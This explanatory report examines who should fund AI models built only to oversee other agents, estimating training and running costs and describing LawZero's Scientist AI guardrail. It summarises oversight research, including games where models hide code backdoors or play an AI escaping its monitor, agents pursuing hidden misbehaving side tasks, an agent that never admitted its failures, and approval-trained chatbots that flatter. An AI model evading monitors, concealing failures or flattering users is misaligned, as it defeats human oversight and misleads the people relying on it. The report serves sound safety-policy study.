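# Who should pay to train frontier-scale AI models whose only job is oversight

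## What an oversight-only model is and why its funding is a problem

An oversight-only model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that is trained to assess or block the actions of other AI systems and is not offered as a general commercial product. It would mostly monitor agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, such as writing and running code, sending messages or moving money. A few companies train the most capable agents and earn revenue by selling access to them. An oversight-only model has no comparable income. If it has to be about as capable as the agents it checks, it may also cost about as much to train, so someone has to decide who pays before anyone can build it.

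Suppose a business asks an agent to free space on its servers, and the agent proposes to delete a folder of old backups. Before the command runs, the overseer receives the instruction, the state of the system and the proposed command, and estimates the probability that the deletion would do serious harm. If the estimate is one in ten thousand, the command runs. If it is one in five, the overseer blocks the command and the agent must propose something else. An estimate of one in a hundred might fall between the limits for allowing and blocking a command, in which case a person decides.

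Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give a detailed plan for such a model in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They call it a Scientist AI because its training would reward explaining data and estimating probabilities, and would give it no goals to pursue in the world. As a guardrail, it would first consider the plausible readings of a safety rule. For example, "do not destroy data the business needs" may or may not cover backups that nobody has opened for six years. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action breaks the rule on at least one reading, and reject the action if that probability passed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues would tighten the threshold when the estimate is uncertain, and let the system refer ambiguous or high-risk cases to people.

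Human evaluators, by contrast, test a model, often before its release, and report what they find. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate that the specialised workforce is probably a few hundred full-time staff, including 21 to 50 people at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, both non-profits, and more than 100 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which has £66 million a year. A workforce of that size cannot read every action that agents take in a working day, but an AI model perhaps could. The cost of evaluators is mainly salaries, while an oversight-only model has a training cost, which its makers pay once for each version, and a running cost, which grows with every action it checks.

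A cheaper option is to instruct an existing model to act as a checker, so that nobody has to pay for a new training run. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, includes a guardrail of this type. It receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. When it blocks an action, it returns a short explanation and the agent tries again from the same point. Bengio and colleagues accept adapted language models as a short-term measure, but want the eventual overseer trained from scratch, because a model that learned by imitating people could have human-like goals. Much of the funding problem depends on whether they are right. If a reused commercial model is good enough, oversight is a running cost that a developer can add to the price of its product.

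*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), a theoretical paper on the limits of filters, finds it unclear why anyone would use an untrusted agent if its guardrail must be as intelligent and needs similar computing power. One answer is that customers want agents that do things, and Bengio and colleagues offer their guardrail partly for agents that companies will build regardless of the risk. The overseer is still useful in that case, but using it means paying for two expensive models when only one does the customer's work.

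### Who gains and who pays

A developer that prevents an accident keeps only part of the benefit. It avoids lawsuits and lost customers, but most of the people a large accident would have harmed may never have been its customers. Economists call harm to such outsiders a negative externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applied the idea to AI and predicted that companies would invest too little in safety, especially where customers cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Legal liability only partly corrects this because, as *From Principles to Rules* (2024) observes, some harms could exceed what a developer is able to compensate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) singles out harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and the developer may never have to pay for these.

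Safety is also a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as other examples. They argue that markets may supply too little AI safety because its benefits spread widely while its costs fall on the company that takes the precautions. The oversight model itself is what economists call a club good, like a satellite network, because its owner could restrict access and charge for each check. Fees could therefore recover some of the cost from businesses that use agents, but bystanders would benefit from the lower risk without paying.

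Free riding means taking such a benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose three developers are each deciding whether to put $100 million into a shared overseer. Each $100 million contribution lowers every developer's expected losses from accidents by $40 million, no matter who paid, and lowers the combined expected losses of people outside the three companies by $200 million. Each contribution is therefore worth $320 million in all. The table shows one developer's net result, in millions of dollars.

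| Other developers that pay | This developer pays | This developer declines |
|---|---|---|
| None | −60 | 0 |
| One | −20 | +40 |
| Two | +20 | +80 |

Each developer is $60 million better off declining, whatever the other two do. So all three decline and gain nothing. If they had all paid, each would have come out $20 million ahead, and outsiders would have received $600 million of protection.

A contract that took effect only if all three developers signed would solve the problem among them, because any developer that refused would stop the project and lose its own gain from it. Competition makes such a contract harder to reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind rivals that put speed first. A developer that fears losing ground to a fourth company outside the contract has to include that loss in its decision. The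 three would also spend too little under the contract. They would stop once a further $100 million saved each of them only $30 million, even if outsiders still stood to gain far more than the cost.

The free-riding argument predicts too little spending on oversight, but not zero. A developer that saved $110 million for every $100 million it spent would pay alone and let the others benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues call such actors a "privileged group", a term from the economist Mancur Olson, though they are referring to powerful states. Customers might also reward the safer company. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which makes the free-riding argument about training data that improves safety, concedes that a careful developer's disadvantage depends on how buyers respond.

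*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) identifies a further obstacle, which is that safety research has large upfront fixed costs and competitors benefit from its results. Governments usually respond to this combination with research grants. The paper adds a less familiar remedy, compulsory insurance. If the AI companies jointly owned the insurer, a law requiring them to buy cover would in effect force them all into a joint venture on safety research. In the example above, the law would replace the contract that the three developers could not agree on.

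### Why a buyer may want a lenient overseer

Even a developer that does pay may not want a strict overseer, because each blocked action makes the agent finish a task late or not at all, and the customer notices. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes a toy experiment in which an agent chose repeatedly between options, some of which could kill it, while a guardrail rejected those whose estimated chance of harm exceeded a set threshold. When the guardrail knew the true probabilities, a sufficiently low threshold kept deaths near zero, but deaths were frequent at a threshold of 0.1, so a better model does not protect against a threshold that is set too high.

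In the same experiment, loosening another guardrail let the agent collect more reward up to a point, after which early deaths began to reduce its total. The simulated agent was harmed by its own accidents, so a developer whose accidents mainly harm other people would reach that turning point much later.

An overseer is captured when it comes to serve those it oversees, whether through money, staff, information or politics. This can happen without bribery. Brundage and colleagues describe how auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine can drift, consciously or not, towards favourable results, and they cite the rubber-stamping in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. A rule that payment must not depend on the findings helps only partly, because the auditor still wants next year's contract. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence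 once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. If three developers shared the cost of an overseer equally, each would supply about 33% of its funding.

### Choosing a payer

In *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, Parker, Miller and Levaunt (2025) ask who might pay for foundation models, the large general models that others adapt to many tasks. They set out plausible futures according to who pays for training, so that governments and companies can consider when each way of funding is appropriate. They start from the fast-growing need for electricity and advanced chips, and from a disagreement over who should fund development. Some people want governments to pool national and global resources for massive investments, hoping for large gains in productivity and well-being and a first-mover advantage. Others think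 the private sector can raise the money.

Both positions depend on returns that an oversight-only model would barely produce. It might raise productivity indirectly, if businesses trusted agents with more work because a reliable model was checking them, but its main benefit is preventing accidents. This weakens the case for private investment much more than the case for public money, because a government, unlike an investor, can count harm avoided among its citizens as a return.

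At least four principles could determine who should pay. One is that whoever creates the risk should pay, which here means the developers. This puts the cost of precautions on those who make the decisions. It also answers Blomquist and colleagues' worry that talk of collective responsibility could make the leading companies less accountable. But the overseer would then get its income from the companies it oversees.

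If the beneficiaries pay, the money comes from the general public, through taxes, or from businesses that rely on agents in high-stakes work. Tax funding still allows free riding between countries, because an overseer funded by one country's taxpayers also protects people in countries that contributed nothing.

Under the ability-to-pay principle, the largest technology companies, rich governments and foundations that hold AI wealth should pay. This is the most practical of the four principles, but it creates the weakest obligation, because donors who can afford to give are still free to stop.

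The remaining principle is to choose the payer with the least interest in the result. This rules out developers and their shareholders, but a payer with no stake in the result has little reason to keep paying for it. A payer that benefits from an accurate result would be better. Brundage and colleagues suggest insurers for this reason, since an insurer that misjudges a risk pays the claims, though policy limits cap the insurer's losses.

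No single payer satisfies all four, but a levy can separate who supplies the money from who controls it. The law would require developers, who create the risk, to pay a charge for a stated purpose, and another body would spend the money. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a substantial expansion of AI auditing. But they have in mind a profession of a few hundred people, and the money needed to double its size might cover only a small part of a training run.

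### Independence and how to test for it

Money is only one way a developer can hold power over its overseer. Independence has four parts: income, control of the model, access to what the model must check, and power to act on its findings. An overseer can have any of these without the others.

Independent income means no developer can cut the budget because of an unwelcome result. Control of the model means holding its trained parameters, deciding when to retrain it and setting its threshold. A foundation could pay for the entire training run, give copies to the developers and have no say when one of them loosened the threshold on its own servers.

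Access is hard to secure because the overseer must see each proposed action before it runs, inside the developer's own systems and with enough context to judge it. Outside evaluators already depend on developers' goodwill to see future models, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence may pressure them to soften their conclusions. The same pressure would exist even if a government paid for everything. An overseer with the power to act can block an action before it runs, as the guardrail in *OSGuard* does, whereas one that can only file reports depends on someone else to stop the agent.

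Five questions bring these differences out in any funding arrangement:

1. Who pays, and how much?
2. Who controls the spending?
3. Who holds the model?
4. What happens when a finding displeases the payer?
5. Could the sum reach frontier scale, meaning training with about as much computing as the most capable current models use?

The last question is there because most existing arrangements for funding an overseer, in AI and in other industries, pay for people and institutions rather than models. LawZero, a non-profit Yoshua Bengio founded to build a Scientist AI, is the exception. An arrangement can make its inspectors fully independent and still raise only a small fraction of what a frontier training run costs.

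## How capable an overseer must be and what it would cost

The cost of training an oversight-only model depends mainly on how capable it has to be compared with the agents it checks. If it has to match them, someone must pay for a frontier training run every year or so. If a much weaker model is enough, training may cost a hundredth as much or less.

### Whether an overseer must match the agent

To check an action, the overseer has to predict its consequences. In the example of the old backups, an agent that understands the company's systems well may know that the folder holds the only copy of some customer records, while a weaker overseer sees a routine clean-up. The check can fail in this way even if the agent means no harm. A malicious agent could look for harmful actions that seem routine, and a more capable one would probably find more.

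Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A sudoku that takes half an hour to solve takes a minute to check. The overseer also has a narrower job than the agent, because it doesn't have to find a plan that works and can refuse an action whenever it is unsure. A wrong refusal wastes the customer's time but does not cause an accident. Checking an agent's action can still be harder than checking a sudoku, because no fixed rules settle whether a business will need a deleted folder in six months.

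Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system that may be more capable than its supervisor. In an early experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues gave people difficult tasks and a chat assistant that made mistakes. People with the assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. Later methods add more structure, such as debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that this competition can bring out information the judge would otherwise miss. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that many researchers have used feedback from small specialised checkers to improve a strong language model in some respect.

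None of this shows how far an overseer can fall behind the model it oversees. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by having language models play four games against each other. One side, the Guard, plays the overseer, and the other tries to get past it.

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) talk and vote to identify the one hidden opponent among them.
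- In Debate, a judge (the Guard) reads three rounds of argument between two models and decides which side is correct.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and the Guard inspects the program.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company and the Guard plays the company's monitor, while a third model narrates five simulated months and rules on the outcome.

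Engels and colleagues gave each model one score as a Guard and another as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess. The difference between the two players' scores determines the Guard's chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − Guard's score) / 400))

A Guard with the same score as its opponent wins half the time, and one 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with each model's general capability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line with general capability, and level off once the model played as well as possible. A simple counting game showed all three stages.

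The slope of the rising part matters for a budget because it shows how much protection a more capable overseer adds. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, a Guard's score rose faster with general capability than an opponent's did, and in Debate and Wargames the opponent's barely rose. This favours spending more on the overseer. In Backdoor Code, the Guards started with an advantage, and even the strongest opponents got past the weakest Guards only about half the time. But the Guards' scores barely rose with capability while the opponents' rose steeply, so a more capable overseer would gain little. Stronger opponents succeeded more often because more of their flawed programs ran properly, not because the flaws were harder to spot.

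Engels and colleagues also analyzed oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Each stage is easier than one large jump, but every stage has to succeed, so three stages with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 51% of the time. The table shows the estimated chance of success with the best number of stages, when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general capability.

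| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who chose at random would be right half the time. Success generally becomes less likely as the gap widens. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a US standard for nuclear reactors that requires the chance of core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 per year.

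A 400-point gap is large, since voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. The games were also simple, the opponents deceived only because the researchers told them to, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts, but they give strong reason to doubt that a far weaker overseer would be enough on its own.

*Interactive Monitoring* (2026) compares monitors weaker than the agents they watched with monitors stronger than them. The monitor questioned an agent while it worked, and the researchers measured how often the agent completed a side task that counted as misbehaviour. They ranked the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, on which the monitors ranged from 134.3 (GPT-4.1 mini) to 157.6 (Claude Opus 4.7). Intensive questioning cut misbehaviour by 13.3 percentage points in the six pairings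 with a weaker monitor and by 27.2 points in the six with a stronger one, relative to an agent that expected oversight but did not face this questioning.

The weaker monitors still helped, achieving about half as much as the stronger ones. The uncertainty ranges overlap (3.9 to 23.9 points for weaker monitors and 11.1 to 43.9 for stronger ones), and the monitors differed in more than capability, so the comparison does not prove that capability caused the difference.

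The best evidence against needing frontier scale comes from *The Oversight Gap* (2026), which tested nine language models as monitors. It varied how much evidence of a problem each monitor could see, which let the researchers calculate the best possible score. The models did little better than guessing. When the evidence was clearest, they scored on average 39.1 points below the best possible score, which a 20-line program reached. The more capable models showed no clear advantage, although with nine models the researchers could have detected only a large one.

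Once the researchers told the models what to compare, the models did the comparison almost perfectly. Even with the procedure, 16.2 points of the shortfall remained, which greater capability might reduce. For checks like this one, a funder would do better to pay people to work out what the monitor should look for than to pay for a larger model, though this only works for harms that somebody has anticipated.

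A capable agent's reports on itself cannot replace an overseer. *CURA*, a 2026 paper on alarms for agents that operate computers, compared two agents on 361 tasks. The weaker agent completed 113 tasks and admitted failure 142 times. The stronger one completed 290 and admitted failure in none of the 71 it failed.

Weaker overseers can therefore do useful work, and on some well-defined checks they may do as well as stronger ones. But none of these experiments shows that a weaker overseer would be reliable against an agent far more capable than itself. Funders don't yet know whether an overseer must be frontier-scale, so it is worth estimating the cost of both a frontier-scale overseer and a smaller one.

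### The cost of one training run

Developers train models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips they can rent by the hour. The number of hours depends on the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), the chip's peak speed in operations per second, and utilisation, the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice. Denain and Wu (2026) wrote *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. In it, they use the following calculation.

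GPU-hours = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

Suppose a training run needs 10^26 operations, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, runs at 40% of that speed and costs $2 an hour. Each chip then performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour (3,600 seconds), so the run takes about 69 million GPU-hours and costs about $140 million. On 100,000 chips, it would last 29 days. A run of 10^27 operations would take about 690 million GPU-hours, cost about $1.4 billion and last more than nine months on the same chips.

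Renting a chip cost more than $2 an hour in late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 for Nvidia's H100 in an index of actual deals and a median advertised price of $3.53. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median H100 prices in early November of $3.92 on demand and $3.26 reserved in advance. Nvidia's newer B300 cost $9.32 on demand and $5.02 reserved. The H100 has a peak speed of 0.989 × 10^15 operations per second. The table uses 2.25 × 10^15 for the B300 and keeps utilisation at 40%.

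| Chip and hourly price | GPU-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Cost of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures above, $2.00 | 69 million | $139 million | $1.39 billion |
| H100, actual deals, $2.74 | 70 million | $192 million | $1.92 billion |
| H100, reserved, $3.26 | 70 million | $229 million | $2.29 billion |
| B300, reserved, $5.02 | 31 million | $155 million | $1.55 billion |
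| B300, on demand, $9.32 | 31 million | $288 million | $2.88 billion |

The newer B300 chip is cheaper for this purpose when reserved, despite its higher hourly price, because it does more than twice as much work per hour. But it may be hard to find, since Sarı could confirm availability for only 10% of its listings.

Low utilisation can raise the cost more than the choice of chip does. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for ordinary training. They assume less for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards, because the chips spend much of their time generating the attempts. At 10% utilisation, every cost in the table would be four times higher. That higher cost would apply to much of the training of an overseer that learned mainly by practising judgements.

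The buyer's credit also affects the price of computing. Anthropic, which published its accounts in 2026 before a planned sale of shares, said that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year contracts (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It still bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in one quarter (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Suppliers are unlikely to offer long contracts to a non-profit with a two-year grant, so it might pay the higher price for all its computing. Owning a data centre would require even more money at the start. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion.

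### What developers actually spend

The most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. That is about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023, so the record cost has roughly doubled each year. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

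These estimates cover energy and the wear on hardware during the run. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average, because developers usually own their chips or rent them on private terms. A run that cost $500 million by the first method might therefore cost an outsider $1 billion. At the B300 prices in the table, $1 billion would pay for between 3.5 × 10^26 and 6.5 × 10^26 operations. Frontier scale in 2026 is probably between the two worked examples.

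A developer's research computing budget is much larger than the cost of its final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of that went to the final training runs of released models. They made similar estimates for two Chinese developers that published accounts before listing their shares in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai.

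Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Its later accounts combine training with the cost of serving customers. That combined total was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), and computing costs were $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). The company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, and Epoch AI calculates that its spending is growing fourfold each year. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026.

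An overseer's training run looks small compared with these budgets. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres have the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, which could supply about 41 million GPU-hours a day. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations would use all of that capacity for less than two days, and one of 10^27 for about 17 days. A developer could contribute this computing time without paying rent, though it would have to delay other work.

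### What the final run leaves out

Experiments and failed runs are the largest omitted cost. A team tries ideas on small models before it commits to a large one, and some large runs produce nothing it wants to release. Multiplying the cost of the final run by four to ten may overstate the cost of an overseer, because developers' budgets also pay for research on other products and future models. A team that follows the frontier might save money by copying methods that already work. The final run's share of spending was higher at MiniMax, which fits that idea, but the share at Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose would also need new training methods, which a team could not copy from an existing product.

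An overseer also needs unusual training data: records of what agents did, what happened as a result, and whether a careful person would have allowed it. Developers hold most of these records, and people must judge the hard cases. If two experts each spent half an hour on each of 200,000 cases, at $100 an hour per expert, their work would cost $20 million.

Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing the models that Epoch AI examined in 2024. That share has probably fallen as computing budgets have grown, but an overseer would have to recruit from the same small group of people as the developers. The UK's AI Security Institute has an annual budget of £66 million, which gives a rough idea of what a serious team costs before it trains a large model.

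Security adds to the cost because anyone who stole a copy of the overseer could study its mistakes in private. The team would need to protect the model at every site where it runs, about as carefully as developers protect their own models.

Replacing the overseer is the cost that a donor is most likely to underestimate. If the price of a frontier run keeps doubling every year, an overseer that costs $1 billion in its first year will cost $2 billion in the second and $4 billion in the third, or $7 billion in total. A donor could choose not to replace the overseer, but the capability gap between it and the models it oversees would widen every year. Engels and colleagues point out that even a small chance of failure adds up over repeated replacements. With a 10% chance of failure in each generation, the chance of avoiding any failure falls below half after seven generations.

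### Three routes to an overseer

The most expensive route, which Bengio and colleagues eventually want, is to train the overseer from scratch with 10^26 to 10^27 operations. At the reserved B300 price, the final run costs $155 million to $1.55 billion. If that run accounts for 22.6% of all research computing, as at MiniMax, the full computing bill is $690 million to $6.9 billion. At OpenAI's share of 9.6%, the upper figure would be about $16 billion.

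A team could instead take an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and train it further as an overseer. The publisher has already paid for the expensive initial training. However, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the best open-weight models trail closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 leading the open-weight group. If the further training and testing took another five months, the overseer would be about a year behind when it was first used. It might also keep the human-like goals that worry Bengio and colleagues. This approach also depends on companies continuing to publish their best models.

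The amount of further training an overseer would need is uncertain, but a reasonable range is 10^24 to 10^25 operations, or 1% to 10% of the smaller from-scratch run. Much of it would be reinforcement learning, so the cost estimate should assume 10% utilisation. The final run would then cost $6 million to $62 million, and all research computing would cost $27 million to $270 million. The $270 million figure is more than either MiniMax or Z.ai spent on research computing in a year, so it should be generous.

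The cheapest option is to train a small monitor for a few specified harms, such as deleting data or sending money to a new account. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of one), so a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would need about 10^23 operations. A final training run of 10^23 to 10^24 operations costs $155,000 to $1.55 million, and salaries and data make up most of the budget. Such a monitor would judge unfamiliar plans poorly, but *The Oversight Gap* gives some reason to think it could do well where people can state exactly what it should compare.

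The table adds an allowance for staff, data and security, which is a round number in each case.

| Route | FLOP in the final run | All research computing | Staff, data and security | Total for one version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From nothing | 10^26 to 10^27 | $690 million to $6.9 billion | $100 million to $500 million | $0.8 billion to $7.4 billion |
| Further training of an open-weight model | 10^24 to 10^25 | $27 million to $270 million | $20 million to $100 million | $47 million to $370 million |
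| Small specialised monitor | 10^23 to 10^24 | $0.7 million to $7 million | $5 million to $20 million | $6 million to $27 million |

The upper estimate for training a model from scratch is well above Anthropic's training budget for 2025. A large foundation or a single government department could afford either of the other two routes, so who can pay could depend on how capable the overseer must be.

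### The cost of running it

Once the overseer is trained, every check costs money. A simple estimate of the total multiplies three numbers: the developer's spending on serving its own models, the share of their output that the overseer reads, and the cost of checking a piece of work relative to producing it. Reading is usually cheaper than writing, but the overseer also has to read the instruction and the state of the system, and it may reason before it decides. Suppose a check by an overseer the same size as the model it checks costs half as much as the work.

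Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on serving its models in 2025. An overseer that read 10% of the output would have cost $2.7 billion × 0.1 × 0.5, or $135 million for the year. If serving again takes 40% of Anthropic's computing in 2026, it will cost about $16 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Reading 10% of the output would then cost $800 million a year, and reading all of it would cost $8 billion, more than the largest training budget in the table.

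An overseer that reads a random 10% of an agent's output is a poor substitute for one that reads all of it. If the agent took 20 harmful actions, the overseer would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one, which may be enough to discover a recurring fault. But it would have only a 10% chance of seeing a single disastrous action, and it could not block any action it did not read.

A cheaper arrangement is to have a small monitor read everything and refer doubtful cases to a large one. If the small monitor costs a hundredth as much per check and refers 2% of the work, it would cost $80 million a year and the large one $160 million. The total is 3% of the cost of having the large one read everything. The saving depends on the small monitor referring the right 2%, because the large one never checks a harmful action that the small one fails to refer.

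Better hardware and software are making each check cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But much of the new capacity will go to running more agents, whose work must also be checked. Running costs also rise with the number of developers, whereas a single training run can serve them all. Three developers of Anthropic's size would raise the running cost from $8 billion to $24 billion.

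The final table combines training and running costs for one such developer, assuming a new version each year. A check by an open-weight overseer is assumed to cost a tenth as much as one by a frontier-scale overseer, and a check by the small monitor again a hundredth as much. The open-weight figure is probably cautious, since Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions with efficient open models.

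| Route | Low annual budget | What it assumes | High annual budget | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From nothing | $1.6 billion | 10^26 FLOP; reads 10% of output for $800 million | $15 billion | 10^27 FLOP; reads all output for $8 billion |
| Further training of an open-weight model | $130 million | 10^24 FLOP; reads 10% of output for $80 million | $1.2 billion | 10^25 FLOP; reads all output for $800 million |
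| Small specialised monitor | $14 million | 10^23 FLOP; reads 10% of output for $8 million | $110 million | 10^24 FLOP; reads all output for $80 million |

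## LawZero: private donors, then two governments

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the Scientist AI. The non-profit started with about US$30 million from private donors, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million. Its funding is the best evidence so far of who will pay for an oversight-only model and how much they will give.

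### How the Scientist AI would work

The design centres on the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers would prepare the training data, train the Predictor and use it to check an agent.

Most language models learn by predicting the next word of human-written text, and they might acquire human-like goals this way. The Predictor's training data would instead record most text as a claim that somebody made. For example, the text of a flat-Earth web page would become a record that a certain society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is flat, which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would be recorded as facts.

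The Predictor then learns to explain the records. One possible explanation for a claim is that it is true, and the training method always makes the Predictor assign a probability to that explanation. Suppose 40 companies each report losing data after an agent deleted a folder marked "old". The fact that such folders often hold the only copy of something explains all 40 reports more simply than 40 unrelated mistakes would. Bengio and colleagues assume that true explanations will usually be simpler than the alternatives, and they accept that experiments must confirm this.

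The Predictor is meant to estimate the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data. That reasoner would start with a very wide range of explanations, favour the simpler ones, and weigh each by how well it accounts for the data. Statisticians call the result a Bayesian posterior. No computer can calculate it exactly for a problem of this size, but more computing should bring the Predictor closer to it.

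For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to judge. In the case of the old backups, it might propose "another copy of this folder exists". Suppose the Predictor gives that a probability of 90%, and puts the chance of serious harm from the deletion at 0.1% if another copy exists and 30% if none does. The overall estimate is then:

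0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.031, or about 3%

A person can read the intermediate statement and go and look for the other copy.

A training rule that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance is meant to keep the Predictor from having goals. Nothing that happens after the Predictor gives an answer may affect the training of that version. A chatbot trained on users' approval is rewarded for changing how users feel, which can teach it to flatter them. The Predictor would instead train only on a fixed set of records. Its makers could not choose between two versions based on their effects in use, though they could include those effects in the records used to train a later version.

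Goals come in only when somebody uses the Predictor, through ordinary program code that people can inspect. To check an action, the code asks for the probability of a specified harm if the action goes ahead (p) and if it does not (q), and calculates:

increase in log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

If p is 3.1% and q is 0.1%, the increase is about 3.5, which means the deletion makes the odds of harm about 32 times higher. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 would allow the odds to rise by a factor of at most 2.7, so it would block the command.

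This measure is relative, so a rise from one in a million to ten in a million scores the same as a rise from 1% to 9%, although the second matters far more. The designers can correct for this by treating all probabilities below some floor as equal. With a floor of one in 10,000, the first rise would score zero.

*AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one part of a larger system of controls. In its example, an agent is about to install a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the likely benefits and harms, and the surrounding software compares the forecasts with fixed limits before the patch is installed. *AI Safety* also recommends controls that are at least partly independent of the Predictor, because a guardrail that relies on one model fails whenever that model is confidently wrong.

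### The safety case and its limits

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A nuclear plant's operator, for example, may have to write one before the plant can open. LawZero announced its own safety case on 2 July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. The main claim is that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a chosen limit even with its guardrail in place.

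The argument starts from the number of errors a large harm would require. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to judge about 100 harmful replies to each of them safe, for a total of about 10,000 errors. If 1% of possible Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

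Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. Errors in one network often have a common cause. If a single misconception, such as mistaking talk of self-harm for a joke, produced all 10,000 errors and 1% of Predictors had it, 1% of Predictors would be dangerous.

The theorem itself groups all possible Predictors by their training score, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. It then gives an upper limit:

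probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training begins. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines once C and R are given. Showing that they are small is harder, and nobody can calculate either directly. R should be small if serious harm needs many coordinated errors. C should be small because training never rewards a Predictor for what happens after its answers, so it doesn't directly favour the dangerous ones, though it could still do so by accident. Researchers could look for dangerous Predictors among many trained versions. Finding a lot of them would refute the claim, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finding none would not prove it.

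The Explainer must give its reasons in words, and training penalises reasons that do not support the conclusion. A hidden aim would have to appear either in those reasons or in a pattern of errors that training also penalises. This is a response to the concern that a network can hold beliefs that never show in its answers, and so could hide an aim. Bengio and colleagues concede that it only partly solves the problem, because some of what a network has learned may not be expressible in words.

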